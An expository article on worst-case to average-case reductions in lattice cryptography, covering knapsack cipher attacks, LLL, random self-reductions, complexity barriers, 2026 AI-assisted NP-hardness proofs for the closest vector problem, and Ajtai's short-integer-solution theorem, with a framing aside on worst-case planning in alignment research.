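# Worst-case to average-case reductions in lattice cryptography, and what they imply for worst-case assumptions in alignment research

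## Lattices, hard problems and why cryptography needs random instances to be hard

Lattice cryptography builds encryption schemes and digital signatures on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. The typical problem is to find a short vector in the grid, or the grid point nearest to a given target. This is easy in two dimensions, but in several hundred nobody knows how to do it efficiently for a general lattice, even with a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and other ciphers based on factoring or discrete logarithms, so lattices have become a leading replacement. The US standards institute NIST has already issued a lattice-based standard for agreeing on secret keys.

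A cipher's user draws the secret key at random. If the mathematical problem behind the cipher is hard only on some inputs, a random key may well produce an easy one, and the difficulty of the others doesn't protect the user. Miklós Ajtai solved this problem in 1996, founding the field, by finding random lattice problems that are at least as hard as the hardest instances of related lattice problems. Researchers in AI alignment argue over a similar-sounding choice, whether to plan for the worst case or the typical one, and Ajtai's theorem and its successors are among the clearest examples of a mathematical link between the two.

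### Two notions of hardness

Write n for the size of a problem's inputs, and call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. There are then two things "hard" can mean:

- Worst-case hardness: for every efficient algorithm, there is an input on which it fails.
- Average-case hardness, relative to a stated distribution of inputs: for every efficient algorithm, the probability that it succeeds on an input from that distribution is negligible. Negligible means that, as n grows, the probability eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every constant c.

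The order of the quantifiers matters in the worst-case definition because the bad input must be allowed to differ from one algorithm to the next. For any single input, there is a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it. Strictly, each algorithm must fail on infinitely many inputs, or a finite table of answers would patch it. The name "average-case" is slightly misleading, since cryptographers want nearly every instance to be hard. An attack that breaks one key in a thousand is a disaster for the cipher. Stony Brook University's *Breaking Knapsack Cryptosystems* likewise notes that an attack need not crack every instance to call a system into question.

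Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, because an algorithm that solved every input would also solve random ones. The converse fails, so worst-case hardness is the weaker assumption, and a cipher that needs only this assumption is less risky. "Worst case" describes a demand on the attacker's algorithm, which has to solve every input, so the term can make the assumption sound stronger than it is.

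Ajtai (1998) noted in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems* that nobody could prove that any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, is hard. Researchers instead assume that some well-studied problem is hard. These assumptions usually concern the worst case, but a cipher needs a problem that is hard on average.

RSA illustrates the gap between the worst-case hardness of a problem and the security of a cryptosystem. Even a proof that no efficient algorithm factors every number would not guarantee that a particular RSA key is secure, as Cai and Cusick (1999) pointed out in *A Lattice-Based Public-Key Cryptosystem*. Cai's *Some Recent Progress on the Complexity of Lattice Problems* separates three possibilities. Factoring might be hard in general but easy for products of two large primes. It might be hard for some of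 those products but easy for most. And decrypting an RSA message might not require factoring at all. RSA users must also choose a distribution from which to draw the numbers, a practical problem that Regev raised in *Lattice-based Cryptography* (2006). Even numbers are obviously a bad choice, but there may be others to avoid that nobody has noticed yet.

### A hard problem with easy keys

The standard cautionary example is the knapsack cipher that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed in 1978. It was one of the first public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* describes the underlying problem as determining whether some of the numbers in a given list of positive whole numbers add up to a given total. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm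 for every instance of it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

Some knapsacks are easy, though. The list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30 is superincreasing, meaning that each number exceeds the sum of all those before it, so one pass from the largest number down solves the knapsack. To make 23, the solver leaves out 30, takes 14 and 7, leaves out 3 and takes 2. Merkle and Hellman kept a list like this as the private key and disguised it by modular multiplication. With multiplier 17 and modulus 61, the public key is 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. A sender with the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 147. The recipient multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the 17 modulo 61, gets 23, and reads off the bits.

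An eavesdropper faces a knapsack made by disguising a superincreasing list. By 1982 Adi Shamir had found a way to compute, from the public numbers alone, a multiplier and modulus that turn them back into a superincreasing list. His method works on nearly all keys once the list is long. *Scientific American* mistakenly reported that Shamir had found a fast algorithm for the knapsack problem itself, an error that Lenstra corrected in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. Shamir had solved only the knapsacks that Merkle and Hellman's key generator produces. This broke the basic cipher, but the general knapsack problem remained NP-hard.

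Ernest Brickell later broke the general version of the scheme. According to *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, most of the broken knapsack ciphers had a concealed superincreasing list, and in 1999 Cai and Cusick reported that essentially all proposals of this type had failed. Before Ajtai, cryptographers used lattices to break ciphers. One family of attacks, which Stamp presents for students in *Lattice Reduction Attack on the Knapsack*, builds a lattice in which the secret bits appear as the coordinates of an unusually short vector, then searches for that vector.

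### Lattices, bases and short vectors

A set of n linearly independent vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ in n-dimensional space generates a lattice, which consists of all sums $z_1b_1 + \dots + z_nb_n$ with integer coefficients. The vectors are called a basis of the lattice. In two or more dimensions, every lattice has infinitely many bases, and for any two of them there is a square integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 that converts one into the other.

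Some bases are far more useful than others. Let $g_1 = (2, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 3)$. They are nearly perpendicular, with lengths of about 2.24 and 3.16. Now let

$$c_1 = 3g_1 + 2g_2 = (4, 9), \qquad c_2 = 4g_1 + 3g_2 = (5, 13).$$

The vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are long, with lengths of about 9.85 and 13.93, and point in almost the same direction. They still generate the same lattice as $g_1$ and $g_2$, because $g_1 = 3c_1 - 2c_2$ and $g_2 = -4c_1 + 3c_2$.

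Suppose the task is to find the lattice point nearest to the target (1.4, 4.3). A natural method is to write the target in terms of the basis and round the coefficients. In the good basis the coefficients are about 1.21 and 1.03, which round to 1 and 1 and give the nearest lattice point, (1, 4), at distance 0.5. In the bad basis they are about −0.47 and 0.66, which round to 0 and 1 and give (5, 13), more than 9 units away. A bad basis is easy to repair in two dimensions, but an attacker working in hundreds of dimensions may have only a bad basis.

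The length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice L is $\lambda_1(L)$. The successive minimum $\lambda_i(L)$ is the smallest radius within which the lattice has i linearly independent vectors. In the example, $\lambda_1 = \sqrt5$ and $\lambda_2 = \sqrt{10}$. The shortest vector problem (SVP) asks for a vector of length $\lambda_1$. Cryptography mostly uses looser versions that accept an answer up to γ times as long as the optimum, where the approximation factor γ is at least 1 and usually grows with n. Three problems recur in the theorems, and *Structured Lattices and Their Applications to Security* (Fukshansky, Hollanti and Njah Nchiwo, 2026) surveys them and several related problems.

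- GapSVP, the decision problem: given a basis and a number r, decide whether $\lambda_1 \le r$ or $\lambda_1 > \gamma r$. The input comes with a promise that one of the two holds.
- SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem: find n linearly independent lattice vectors, none longer than $\gamma\lambda_n$.
- BDD, bounded distance decoding: given a target and a promise that it lies close to the lattice, find the nearest lattice point. If the distance is below $\lambda_1/2$, only one point qualifies.

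A solution to SIVP need not be a basis. In the example with γ = 2, the vectors (1, 4) and (3, −2) are a valid answer, although they generate only half of the lattice points.

### What a reduction is

A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that solves A using any solver for B. It takes an instance of A, prepares one or more instances of B, runs the solver on them, and combines the outputs into an answer to the original instance. It does not depend on how the solver works internally.

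Cryptographers read this as a security proof. If A has no efficient algorithm, then B has none either, since the reduction would convert an algorithm for B into one for A. If B is the task of breaking a cipher, then breaking the cipher is at least as hard as solving A. Regev presents Ajtai's result this way, saying that anyone who can break the scheme, even with small probability, can also solve any instance of a certain lattice problem.

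Algorithm designers use the same kind of theorem to build new algorithms from existing solvers. *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (Aggarwal and Morolia, 2026) finds closest lattice vectors under measures of length other than the Euclidean one. It rescales the coordinates at random and calls an existing Euclidean solver on the rescaled lattice. For a range of these measures, this gave the first algorithm that finds the exact answer in time $2^{O(n)}$ without a promise about the target. This use of a reduction doesn't require assuming that any problem is hard. Whether a given reduction matters as evidence of hardness or as an algorithm depends on whether someone finds a good solver for B.

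To support a cipher's security, a reduction has to turn an arbitrary instance of problem A into something that looks like a freshly drawn key. The proof that knapsacks are NP-hard doesn't do this. It converts other problems into knapsacks of a special form, unrelated to those in Merkle and Hellman's public keys. An algorithm that solves only their keys therefore can't be used in that reduction, and its existence doesn't contradict the proof.

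### How hard the lattice problems are

In two dimensions, Gauss's algorithm finds a shortest vector quickly. It subtracts a whole-number multiple of the shorter vector from the longer one, choosing the multiple that shrinks the longer vector most. It then swaps the two and repeats until subtracting no longer helps. On the bad basis above, three subtractions produce (1, 4), (2, 1) and (−1, 3), in that order, and the algorithm stops.

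The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, carries the idea to n dimensions. Write $b_i^*$ for the part of $b_i$ perpendicular to all earlier basis vectors. LLL first shortens each vector by subtracting whole-number multiples of the earlier ones. Then it compares neighbours $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, ignoring their components along $b_1, \dots, b_{i-1}$, and swaps them if the later one is shorter by more than a factor of $\sqrt3/2$. In Cai's account, two facts make this work:

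- Each swap multiplies a certain product of the lengths $\|b_i^*\|$ by less than $\sqrt3/2$. For a lattice of whole-number vectors that product never drops below 1, so the swaps run out after polynomially many steps.
- Once no swap applies, $\|b_{i+1}^*\|^2 \ge \tfrac12\|b_i^*\|^2$ for every i. Every nonzero lattice vector is at least as long as the shortest $b_i^*$, and it follows that $\|b_1\| \le 2^{(n-1)/2}\lambda_1$.

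LLL runs in polynomial time but guarantees only an exponential approximation factor. In dimension 100, the guarantee allows a vector about 800 trillion times as long as the shortest nonzero one. Later polynomial-time algorithms lower the factor only to slightly below exponential. LLL does far better than its guarantee on lattices that come up in practice, so much better that many cryptographers came to think of lattice reduction as easy, according to *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*.

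Complexity theory offers some support for the belief that better approximations are infeasible to compute, but its NP-hardness results don't cover the approximation factors used in cryptography. Ajtai proved exact SVP NP-hard in 1998 with a reduction that uses randomness. *Euclidean SVP is NP-hard for Cyclic Lattices* (2026) reviews later results, including recent proofs that don't use randomness. The hardness now extends to every constant approximation factor, as *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* (2026) shows. Lattice cryptography, however, uses factors that grow with the dimension n, to about n or beyond. Regev notes that the problem is probably not NP-hard for factors above roughly $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, because both possible answers to GapSVP then have short certificates, which nobody expects of an NP-hard problem.

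Theorists have also derived lower bounds on running time from the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. These bounds no longer support the case for hardness, because preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic, cited in *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (2026), give algorithms that solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. The case for hardness at polynomial factors rests on how slow the best known algorithms are.

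Those have improved quickly in recent years. For exact SVP on every lattice, the best proved running time was about $2^n$ from 2015 until 2026, when a series of papers cut it to $2^{n/2}$ and then lower. *Gaussian Difference Dynamics* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) reached $2^{0.4130n}$ in November. Its figures for the problems defined above, omitting lower-order terms, are as follows.

| Problem, on every lattice | Accuracy | Proved running time |
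|---|---|---|
| SVP | exact | $2^{0.4130n}$ |
| GapSVP | factor 4.15 | $2^{0.2925n}$ |
| SIVP | factor 4 | $2^{0.4611n}$ |
| SIVP | factor of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ | $2^{0.2925n}$ |
| BDD | target within about $0.316\lambda_1$ | $2^{0.2925n}$ once per lattice, then $2^{0.2075n}$ per target |

Approximating SVP takes less time when the allowed factor is larger. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in $2^{n/2+o(n)}$ Time* (Hhan, 2026) gives a time of $2^{n/(2c+2)}$ for a factor of about $n^c$, which is $2^{n/4}$ for a factor of about n and $2^{n/6}$ for about $n^2$. A faster exact solver lowers these exponents, but for any fixed c the time stays exponential in n. For some lattices with extra algebraic structure, however, Anthropic reported a much faster quantum algorithm in November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) records that the company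 found no improvement, classical or quantum, on unstructured lattices.

The new proved bounds don't change the security of deployed schemes, as Hhan says of the $2^{n/2}$ algorithm. Designers already assume that attackers have heuristic algorithms, which work in practice but lack a full proof. The best heuristic algorithms for exact SVP take about $2^{0.2925n}$ steps on an ordinary computer and $2^{0.2563n}$ on a quantum one. In 2026 two groups proved the $2^{0.2925n}$ figure for lattices drawn at random from a standard distribution. The best proved bound for exact SVP on every lattice is still $2^{0.4130n}$, from Gao and colleagues.

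## How a random instance can be as hard as any instance

The simplest reductions from arbitrary instances to random ones stay within a single problem, and complexity theorists call them random self-reductions. They have three parts:

- A randomized map turns any instance into one or more new instances of the same problem. Each new instance, taken alone, follows a fixed distribution that depends only on the size of the original.
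- A solver answers the new instances. It need only work on that distribution, and may fail on part of it.
- A final step computes the answer to the original instance from the solver's answers and the random choices behind the map.

Because the new instances look the same whatever the original was, a solver can't fail selectively on the hard originals.

### Hiding a discrete logarithm

Let p be a prime and g a base whose powers include all the nonzero numbers modulo p. The discrete logarithm of h is the exponent x for which $g^x = h$ modulo p. For example, with p = 11 and g = 2, the powers $2^1, 2^2, \dots, 2^{10}$ modulo 11 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1. Suppose someone wants the logarithm of 9 and has a solver that handles only random inputs.

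1. Draw a random exponent from 0 to 9, say 7, and compute $2^7 = 7$ modulo 11.
2. Multiply 9 by 7 to get 63, which is 8 modulo 11.
3. Ask the solver for the logarithm of 8. The answer is 3.
4. Subtract the 7 again. Exponents wrap around at 10, because $2^{10} = 1$, so 3 − 7 = −4 becomes 6. And $2^6 = 64$ is indeed 9 modulo 11.

A random power of 2 modulo 11 is equally likely to be any of the ten nonzero numbers, and so is its product with 9 or any other nonzero number. We can detect a wrong answer by raising 2 to the proposed exponent. Even a solver that works only on 8 is enough, because we can draw new exponents until the product is 8, which takes ten tries on average. For a large prime, a solver that works on 1% of inputs can find any logarithm in about a hundred tries. So for a fixed prime and base, if the problem is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average.

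The random self-reduction's guarantee holds only within a single group. Multiplying by powers of 2 modulo 11, for example, never produces an instance modulo 13. The reduction therefore doesn't help the user choose p, and some primes are bad choices. If p − 1 has only small prime factors, the Pohlig–Hellman algorithm finds logarithms quickly by working on one factor at a time.

RSA has the same partial guarantee. For one modulus N and public exponent e, an attacker who wants the e-th root of y can multiply y by $r^e$ for a random r, use an algorithm that solves random instances to find the root of the product, and divide by r. Nobody knows a similar reduction from an arbitrary modulus to a random one. It would have to turn any N into a random-looking number whose factors reveal the factors of N, and the obvious operations fail. Multiplying N by a random number leaves N as a divisor, so the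 result still depends on N. Adding a random number hides N, but the factors of the sum have no known relation to those of N. Discrete logarithms in one group are easier to randomize because multiplication changes the answer in a known way.

Cai remarked in a 1999 survey that no other problem in NP believed to lie outside P was known to have a worst-case to average-case connection like the one Ajtai found for lattices. The remark should be read with the scope of Ajtai's theorem in mind, because discrete logarithms also have such a connection, but only within each group separately, while Ajtai's theorem covers every lattice of a given dimension with a single distribution.

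### Permanents on a random line

A different kind of random self-reduction works for the permanent of a matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but computing permanents exactly is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

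In 1991 Richard Lipton showed how to get the permanent of any n × n matrix M, modulo a prime p larger than n + 1, from a program that is right on most matrices. Draw a matrix R with random entries modulo p, and ask the program for the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + (n + 1)R. These are values of

$$q(t) = \operatorname{perm}(M + tR),$$

which is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Its n + 1 values determine it, so interpolation gives q(0), the permanent of M.

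For example, let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. Work modulo 11 and let R have rows (5, 1) and (2, 3). The program returns q(1) = 2, q(2) = 6 and q(3) = 0. For a polynomial of degree 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), which is 6 − 18 + 0 = −12, or 10 modulo 11.

Each matrix given to the program is uniformly random, because tR is uniform for every nonzero t. The matrices depend on one another, since they all lie on one line, but the error estimate doesn't require independence. If the program is wrong on a fraction δ of matrices, the chance that at least one of its n + 1 values is wrong is at most (n + 1)δ. With δ = 1/(3(n + 1)), the final answer is right at least two times in three, and a majority vote over repeated runs makes mistakes rare. For 100 × 100 matrices, the method still works if the program is wrong on one matrix in 303.

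This requirement is far stricter than that of the discrete logarithm reduction, which needs only a small success rate, because nobody knows a quick way to check a permanent. Later versions tolerate an error rate of just under a quarter by querying more points and discarding wrong values with decoding methods from error-correcting codes. Manuel Blum and colleagues introduced the term self-corrector for a reduction that repairs a mostly correct program in this way. Lipton's repair works because the permanent is a polynomial, and a machine-learning model's task need not be one.

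### The barrier for NP-complete problems

Even an extremely hard problem can therefore be as hard on average as in the worst case. If this were true of an NP-complete problem, it would be a large step towards ciphers that need only the assumption that some problem in NP has no efficient algorithm. Worst-case hardness alone isn't enough to make a cipher secure. As Holenstein and Künzler (2013) recount in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi designed an early cryptosystem that is NP-hard to break if the attacker must succeed on every key, but Abraham Lempel then showed how to break it on most keys.

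Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that a random self-reduction is unlikely to fill this gap. They proved that if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, meaning one that fixes all its queries before seeing any answer, then coNP is contained in NP/poly. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable certificates, and NP/poly is NP with a short hint that depends only on the input's length. This containment would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all", to its third level. Most theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse at any level.

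The proof turns the reduction into a way to certify that a logical formula has no solution. A verifier runs the reduction on the formula and gives the resulting random instances to an all-powerful prover, who must say which are solvable and supply a solution for each of those. The prover can't pass off an unsolvable instance as solvable but might falsely claim that a solvable one has no solution. The verifier's hint is the true fraction of random instances that are solvable, so it can catch such lies by running the reduction many times and rejecting if the prover's count of solvable instances falls noticeably short of the expected number. A prover who stays within the margin can lie about only a few instances, so most runs still end with the right answer. Non-adaptivity matters because a single lie could otherwise change all the later queries.

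Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the result in 2003 to reductions between two different problems, with queries that may depend on the input in any way. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The worst-case problem is NP-complete.
- The average-case problem lies in NP, and an efficient algorithm can sample its distribution.
- The reduction is non-adaptive.
- The reduction works with every solver that is good on average, using it only as a black box.

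If such a reduction exists, NP is contained in coNP/poly, and the hierarchy again collapses to the third level. The proof needs an extra step because the known fraction of solvable instances no longer describes the queries directly. The verifier first identifies the heavy queries, which the reduction makes far more often than the average-case distribution would. It can answer "no" to each of these, because they are so rare in that distribution that wrong answers to them don't stop a solver from being good on average. It then hides the remaining queries among fresh samples from the distribution, where the known fraction applies.

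Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey, *Average-Case Complexity*, points out that the theorem doesn't rule out adaptive reductions or reductions that use the solver's code. The second kind has produced partial results. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed how to construct, for any given efficient algorithm that tries to decide satisfiability, a distribution that is hard for that algorithm. But a cipher needs a single distribution that is hard for every efficient algorithm. Adaptive reductions don't help with some forms of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Holenstein and Künzler cite a theorem by Bogdanov and Chin Ho Lee that basing the security of a sufficiently powerful homomorphic scheme on an NP-complete problem would collapse the hierarchy, even with an adaptive reduction.

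### Why lattice cryptography escapes the barrier

Several lattice reductions, including Ajtai's for short integer solutions, are adaptive, but they also avoid the barrier for a more basic reason. The worst-case problems they start from are in both NP and coNP, so they are unlikely to be NP-complete. If an NP-complete problem were in coNP, NP and coNP would be equal.

The argument is easiest to follow for GapCVP, the decision version of the closest vector problem (CVP). Given a lattice, a target t and a radius r, the problem is to decide whether t is within r of the lattice or farther than γr from it. If t is close, the nearby lattice point is a certificate. The hard part is certifying that no lattice point is close to t.

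Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser found an interactive proof that a point t is far from a lattice. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads, it picks a random point in a ball around a lattice point; on tails, it picks one in a ball around a lattice point shifted by t. It shows the prover only the chosen point. If t is far from the lattice, the two sets of balls don't overlap, and the prover can always tell how the coin landed. If t is close, they overlap, and every prover sometimes guesses wrong. In high dimensions, balls overlap very little unless their centres are close together compared with their radius, so the method needs the "far" distance to exceed the "close" distance by a factor γ of about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$.

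Dorit Aharonov and Regev replaced the conversation with a written certificate, at a factor of $c\sqrt n$ for some constant c. It is a list of vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the dual lattice, which contains the vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. After rescaling the instance, the verifier computes

$$f(t) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \cos(2\pi\langle w_i, t\rangle).$$

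At a lattice point, every cosine is 1. If t is far from the lattice and the vectors are sampled at random with Gaussian weights, the average of the cosines is close to 0. The verifier accepts if this average is low and the vectors aren't too long on average in any direction.

The length check stops a dishonest prover from using long dual vectors to make a close target look distant. The integers, a one-dimensional lattice that is its own dual, give a simple example. For the distant target 0.5, the dual vector 1 correctly gives cos(π) = −1, and for the close target 0.01, it gives 0.998. But the dual vector 50 also gives −1 for the target 0.01. With the length check, the inequality $\cos\varphi \ge 1 - \varphi^2/2$ keeps the average high for every close target, whatever list the prover supplies.

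Aharonov and Regev's proof gives c = 100. *Improving the Constant in the Aharonov–Regev Theorem* (Shuhong Gao, 2026) adds two tests of how f changes around the target and lowers the constant to anything above about 0.3676. The result also covers GapSVP. NP would equal coNP if GapCVP were NP-hard at such a factor under a deterministic reduction that produces only instances satisfying the promise. None of this gives an efficient algorithm, because an algorithm would still have to find the list.

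Cryptography uses factors well above $\sqrt n$. Regev's survey puts the best factor for hash functions at about n. Lattice problems at these factors can therefore have worst-case to average-case reductions without contradicting standard beliefs in complexity theory. But lattice cryptography has to assume more than P ≠ NP, because an efficient algorithm for GapSVP at a factor of n would break it and might not make any NP-complete problem easier. The decision versions of factoring and discrete logarithms also lie in both NP and coNP, and a quantum computer can solve them efficiently.

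### What the AI-found proofs of 2026 changed

For over twenty years, the largest factor within which anyone had proved it NP-hard to approximate the closest vector was $n^{a/\log\log n}$ for some constant a, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. AI systems then proved hardness for larger factors within days. At the end of 2026, the known results for ordinary Euclidean length are:

| Approximation factor | Closest vector | Shortest vector |
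|---|---|---|
| Any constant | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for fixed ε between 0 and 1/2 | NP-hard | open |
| $c\sqrt n$ with c above 0.3676 | in NP and coNP | in NP and coNP |
| About n to n², as in cryptography | in NP and coNP | in NP and coNP |
| Slightly below exponential | efficient algorithm | efficient algorithm |

OpenAI took the first step at the start of August, when it published a proof that CVP is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of $n^{1/400}$. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the argument and later translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The tokens for all ten results would have cost about $2,000.

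The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert described what followed on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (*AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, August 2026). A model raised the exponent to 1/28 by choosing better numbers in the same proof, and other people prompting models reached 1/8. A Twitter user called Mira then got models to prove hardness at $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed ε > 0. The podcast's notes link this last result to Song (2026), *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword*, submitted on August 11. Peikert thought the original argument was elegant and unlike anything he had seen, and he would not have bet on the theorem being true.

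The older proof used heavy machinery, but the new one goes almost directly from a 3-SAT formula to a lattice. Shuhong Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains Song's version for graduate students. It begins by rewriting the formula as quadratic equations. If a clause has three literals with values $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3$, each 0 or 1, it is true exactly when

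$$(1-\ell_1)(1-\ell_2)(1-\ell_3) = 0,$$

and one extra variable splits this into two quadratic equations. The reduction then treats products of variables as new unknowns, which makes the equations linear, and adds many redundant equations built from polynomials. A satisfying assignment gives a solution with few nonzero entries. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every solution has more nonzero entries by a factor of $N^{1-\varepsilon}$, where N is the number of unknowns.

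This is already a hard problem about error-correcting codes. The whole-number vectors that reduce modulo 2 to a codeword form a lattice. The number of mismatched entries then becomes a squared distance, so the factor for distances is the square root, $N^{(1-\varepsilon)/2}$, which is why the exponent approaches one half.

The construction is efficient only in the sense that it runs in polynomial time. Gao roughly halves the leading term in the exponent of the lattice dimension. Even so, with ε = 0.1, which gives a factor of $N^{0.45}$, his formula gives a lattice dimension of about $n^{485}$ for a 3-SAT instance with n variables and clauses in total, ignoring logarithmic terms. The theorem therefore gives no information about the lattices used in real schemes, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

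Progress on SVP has been slower, and for Euclidean length, hardness has been proved only for constant factors. The hardness of CVP doesn't carry over to SVP, because the known factor-preserving reduction is from SVP to CVP. Hardness for polynomial factors has been proved only for other measures of length. The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values, so p = 2 gives Euclidean length. *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) adapts OpenAI's method to every p above 2.

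*Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* (Kudria and Luo, 2026) builds on the same ideas and shows a reason the Euclidean case is difficult. One of the bounds in its construction gives a gap of $\kappa^{1-2/p}$, where κ is a parameter that can be made large. In the Euclidean case, p = 2, so the exponent is zero and the gap disappears.

Kudria and Luo also study two problems closer to encryption, BDD and unique-SVP. Decrypting a message is typically a BDD task because the target lies close to the lattice, which isn't guaranteed in the hard CVP instances. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork's early public-key cryptosystem relied on unique-SVP, the task of finding a shortest vector when every lattice vector not parallel to it is longer by some factor. In November, Kudria and Luo proved that, under randomized reductions, BDD is NP-hard at any fixed fraction of $\lambda_1$ below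 one half and unique-SVP is NP-hard at any constant factor. The cryptographic reductions need BDD at distances that shrink relative to $\lambda_1$ as n grows, and unique-SVP with a factor that grows. Neither problem has been proved NP-hard in those ranges for Euclidean length.

So none of these results extends to the factors that cryptography uses, and nobody expects one to for CVP at $c\sqrt n$ or above. Peikert still drew some comfort from them. NP-hardness for CVP now reaches almost to $\sqrt n$, and the best efficient algorithms achieve only nearly exponential factors, so he reasoned that the factors in between, including the roughly n to n² that cryptography needs, are probably hard too. He called this "kind of a vibes thing", and it is weak evidence, because between $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ and n the problem enters coNP and the reason for calling it NP-hard disappears. The new results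 on shortest vectors that Peikert discussed were exact algorithms, not hardness proofs. *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem in $2^{0.7314n+o(n)}$ Time* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026) gives one such algorithm, though faster ones have since been found.

In 2006 Regev considered it unlikely, though not entirely impossible, that better reductions would bring the approximation factor for hash functions below $\sqrt n$. If they did, security could rest on a problem that might be NP-hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a reduction from an NP-complete problem would have to be adaptive or use the attacker's code, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Ajtai's reduction is already adaptive, but it starts from a problem with a much larger factor.

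## Ajtai's theorem on short integer solutions

The random problem in Ajtai's 1996 theorem is to solve linear equations using only small whole numbers. Cryptographers now call it the short integer solution problem, or SIS. Its parameters are the number of equations n, the number of unknowns m, a modulus q and a length bound β.

- Input: an n × m matrix A whose entries are independent and uniformly random among 0, 1, …, q − 1.
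- Output: a nonzero vector z of m whole numbers, with length at most β, such that Az = 0 modulo q.

The length bound makes the problem hard, since without it Gaussian elimination finds a solution quickly. The bound must also be below q, because (q, 0, …, 0) would otherwise solve every instance. The integer vectors z with Az = 0 modulo q form a lattice of dimension m, so SIS is the problem of finding a short vector in a random lattice.

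### Short solutions and collisions

A counting argument shows that short solutions exist. Take n = 2, q = 7, m = 6 and the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 & 2 & 2 & 4 & 2\\ 0 & 4 & 4 & 2 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are 2⁶ = 64 vectors x with entries 0 and 1, but Ax modulo 7 has only 7² = 49 possible values. So two different vectors x and x′ must give the same value, and then A(x − x′) = 0 modulo 7. The second column of A is (6, 4), and the third and fifth columns also add up to (6, 4), so z = (0, 1, −1, 0, −1, 0) is a solution, with length √3. The same argument guarantees a solution with entries −1, 0 and 1, and therefore length at most √m, whenever $2^m > q^n$, or equivalently $m > n\log_2 q$.

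The map from x to Ax modulo q is also a hash function, meaning that it compresses a long string of bits into a shorter one, in this case m bits into about $n\log_2 q$. It does this by adding up the columns of A that x selects. Digital signature schemes usually sign the hash of a document instead of the document, so a forger who found two documents with the same hash could move a signature from one to the other. A family of hash functions is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm has a non-negligible chance of finding two inputs with the same hash for a randomly drawn member.

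Ajtai had proposed this function as one-way, a weaker property that only requires that it be hard to find an input for a given output. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi (1996), in *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems*, observed that essentially the same proof gives collision resistance. Subtracting one colliding input from the other gives a SIS solution with entries −1, 0 and 1. Conversely, any such solution gives a collision between the input that has 1s where the solution has 1s and the input that has 1s where the solution has −1s. With their sample parameters, m = n² and q = n⁷, the function compresses 10,000 bits into about 4,650 when n = 100.

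Hashing is fast, but the matrix that defines each function is large. Regev estimates that it takes about a megabyte to describe when n is several hundred. This size is a main reason for the later interest in structured lattices.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ajtai's own statement from 1998 uses three absolute constants, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. Let m be $c_1 n\log n$ and q be $n^{c_2}$, both rounded down to whole numbers. Suppose an efficient algorithm, given a random matrix A, finds a nonzero solution of length at most n with probability at least one half. Then there is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes a basis of any n-dimensional lattice of whole-number vectors and does the following:

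- It estimates $\lambda_1$, the length of the shortest nonzero vector, to within a factor of $n^{c_3}$.
- It finds a basis whose longest vector is at most $n^{c_3}$ times as long as in the best possible basis. This also solves SIVP, at a slightly larger factor.
- It finds a shortest nonzero vector exactly, provided that every lattice vector up to $n^{c_3}$ times as long is parallel to it.

The algorithm's chance of failure is exponentially small in the length of its input, for every lattice.

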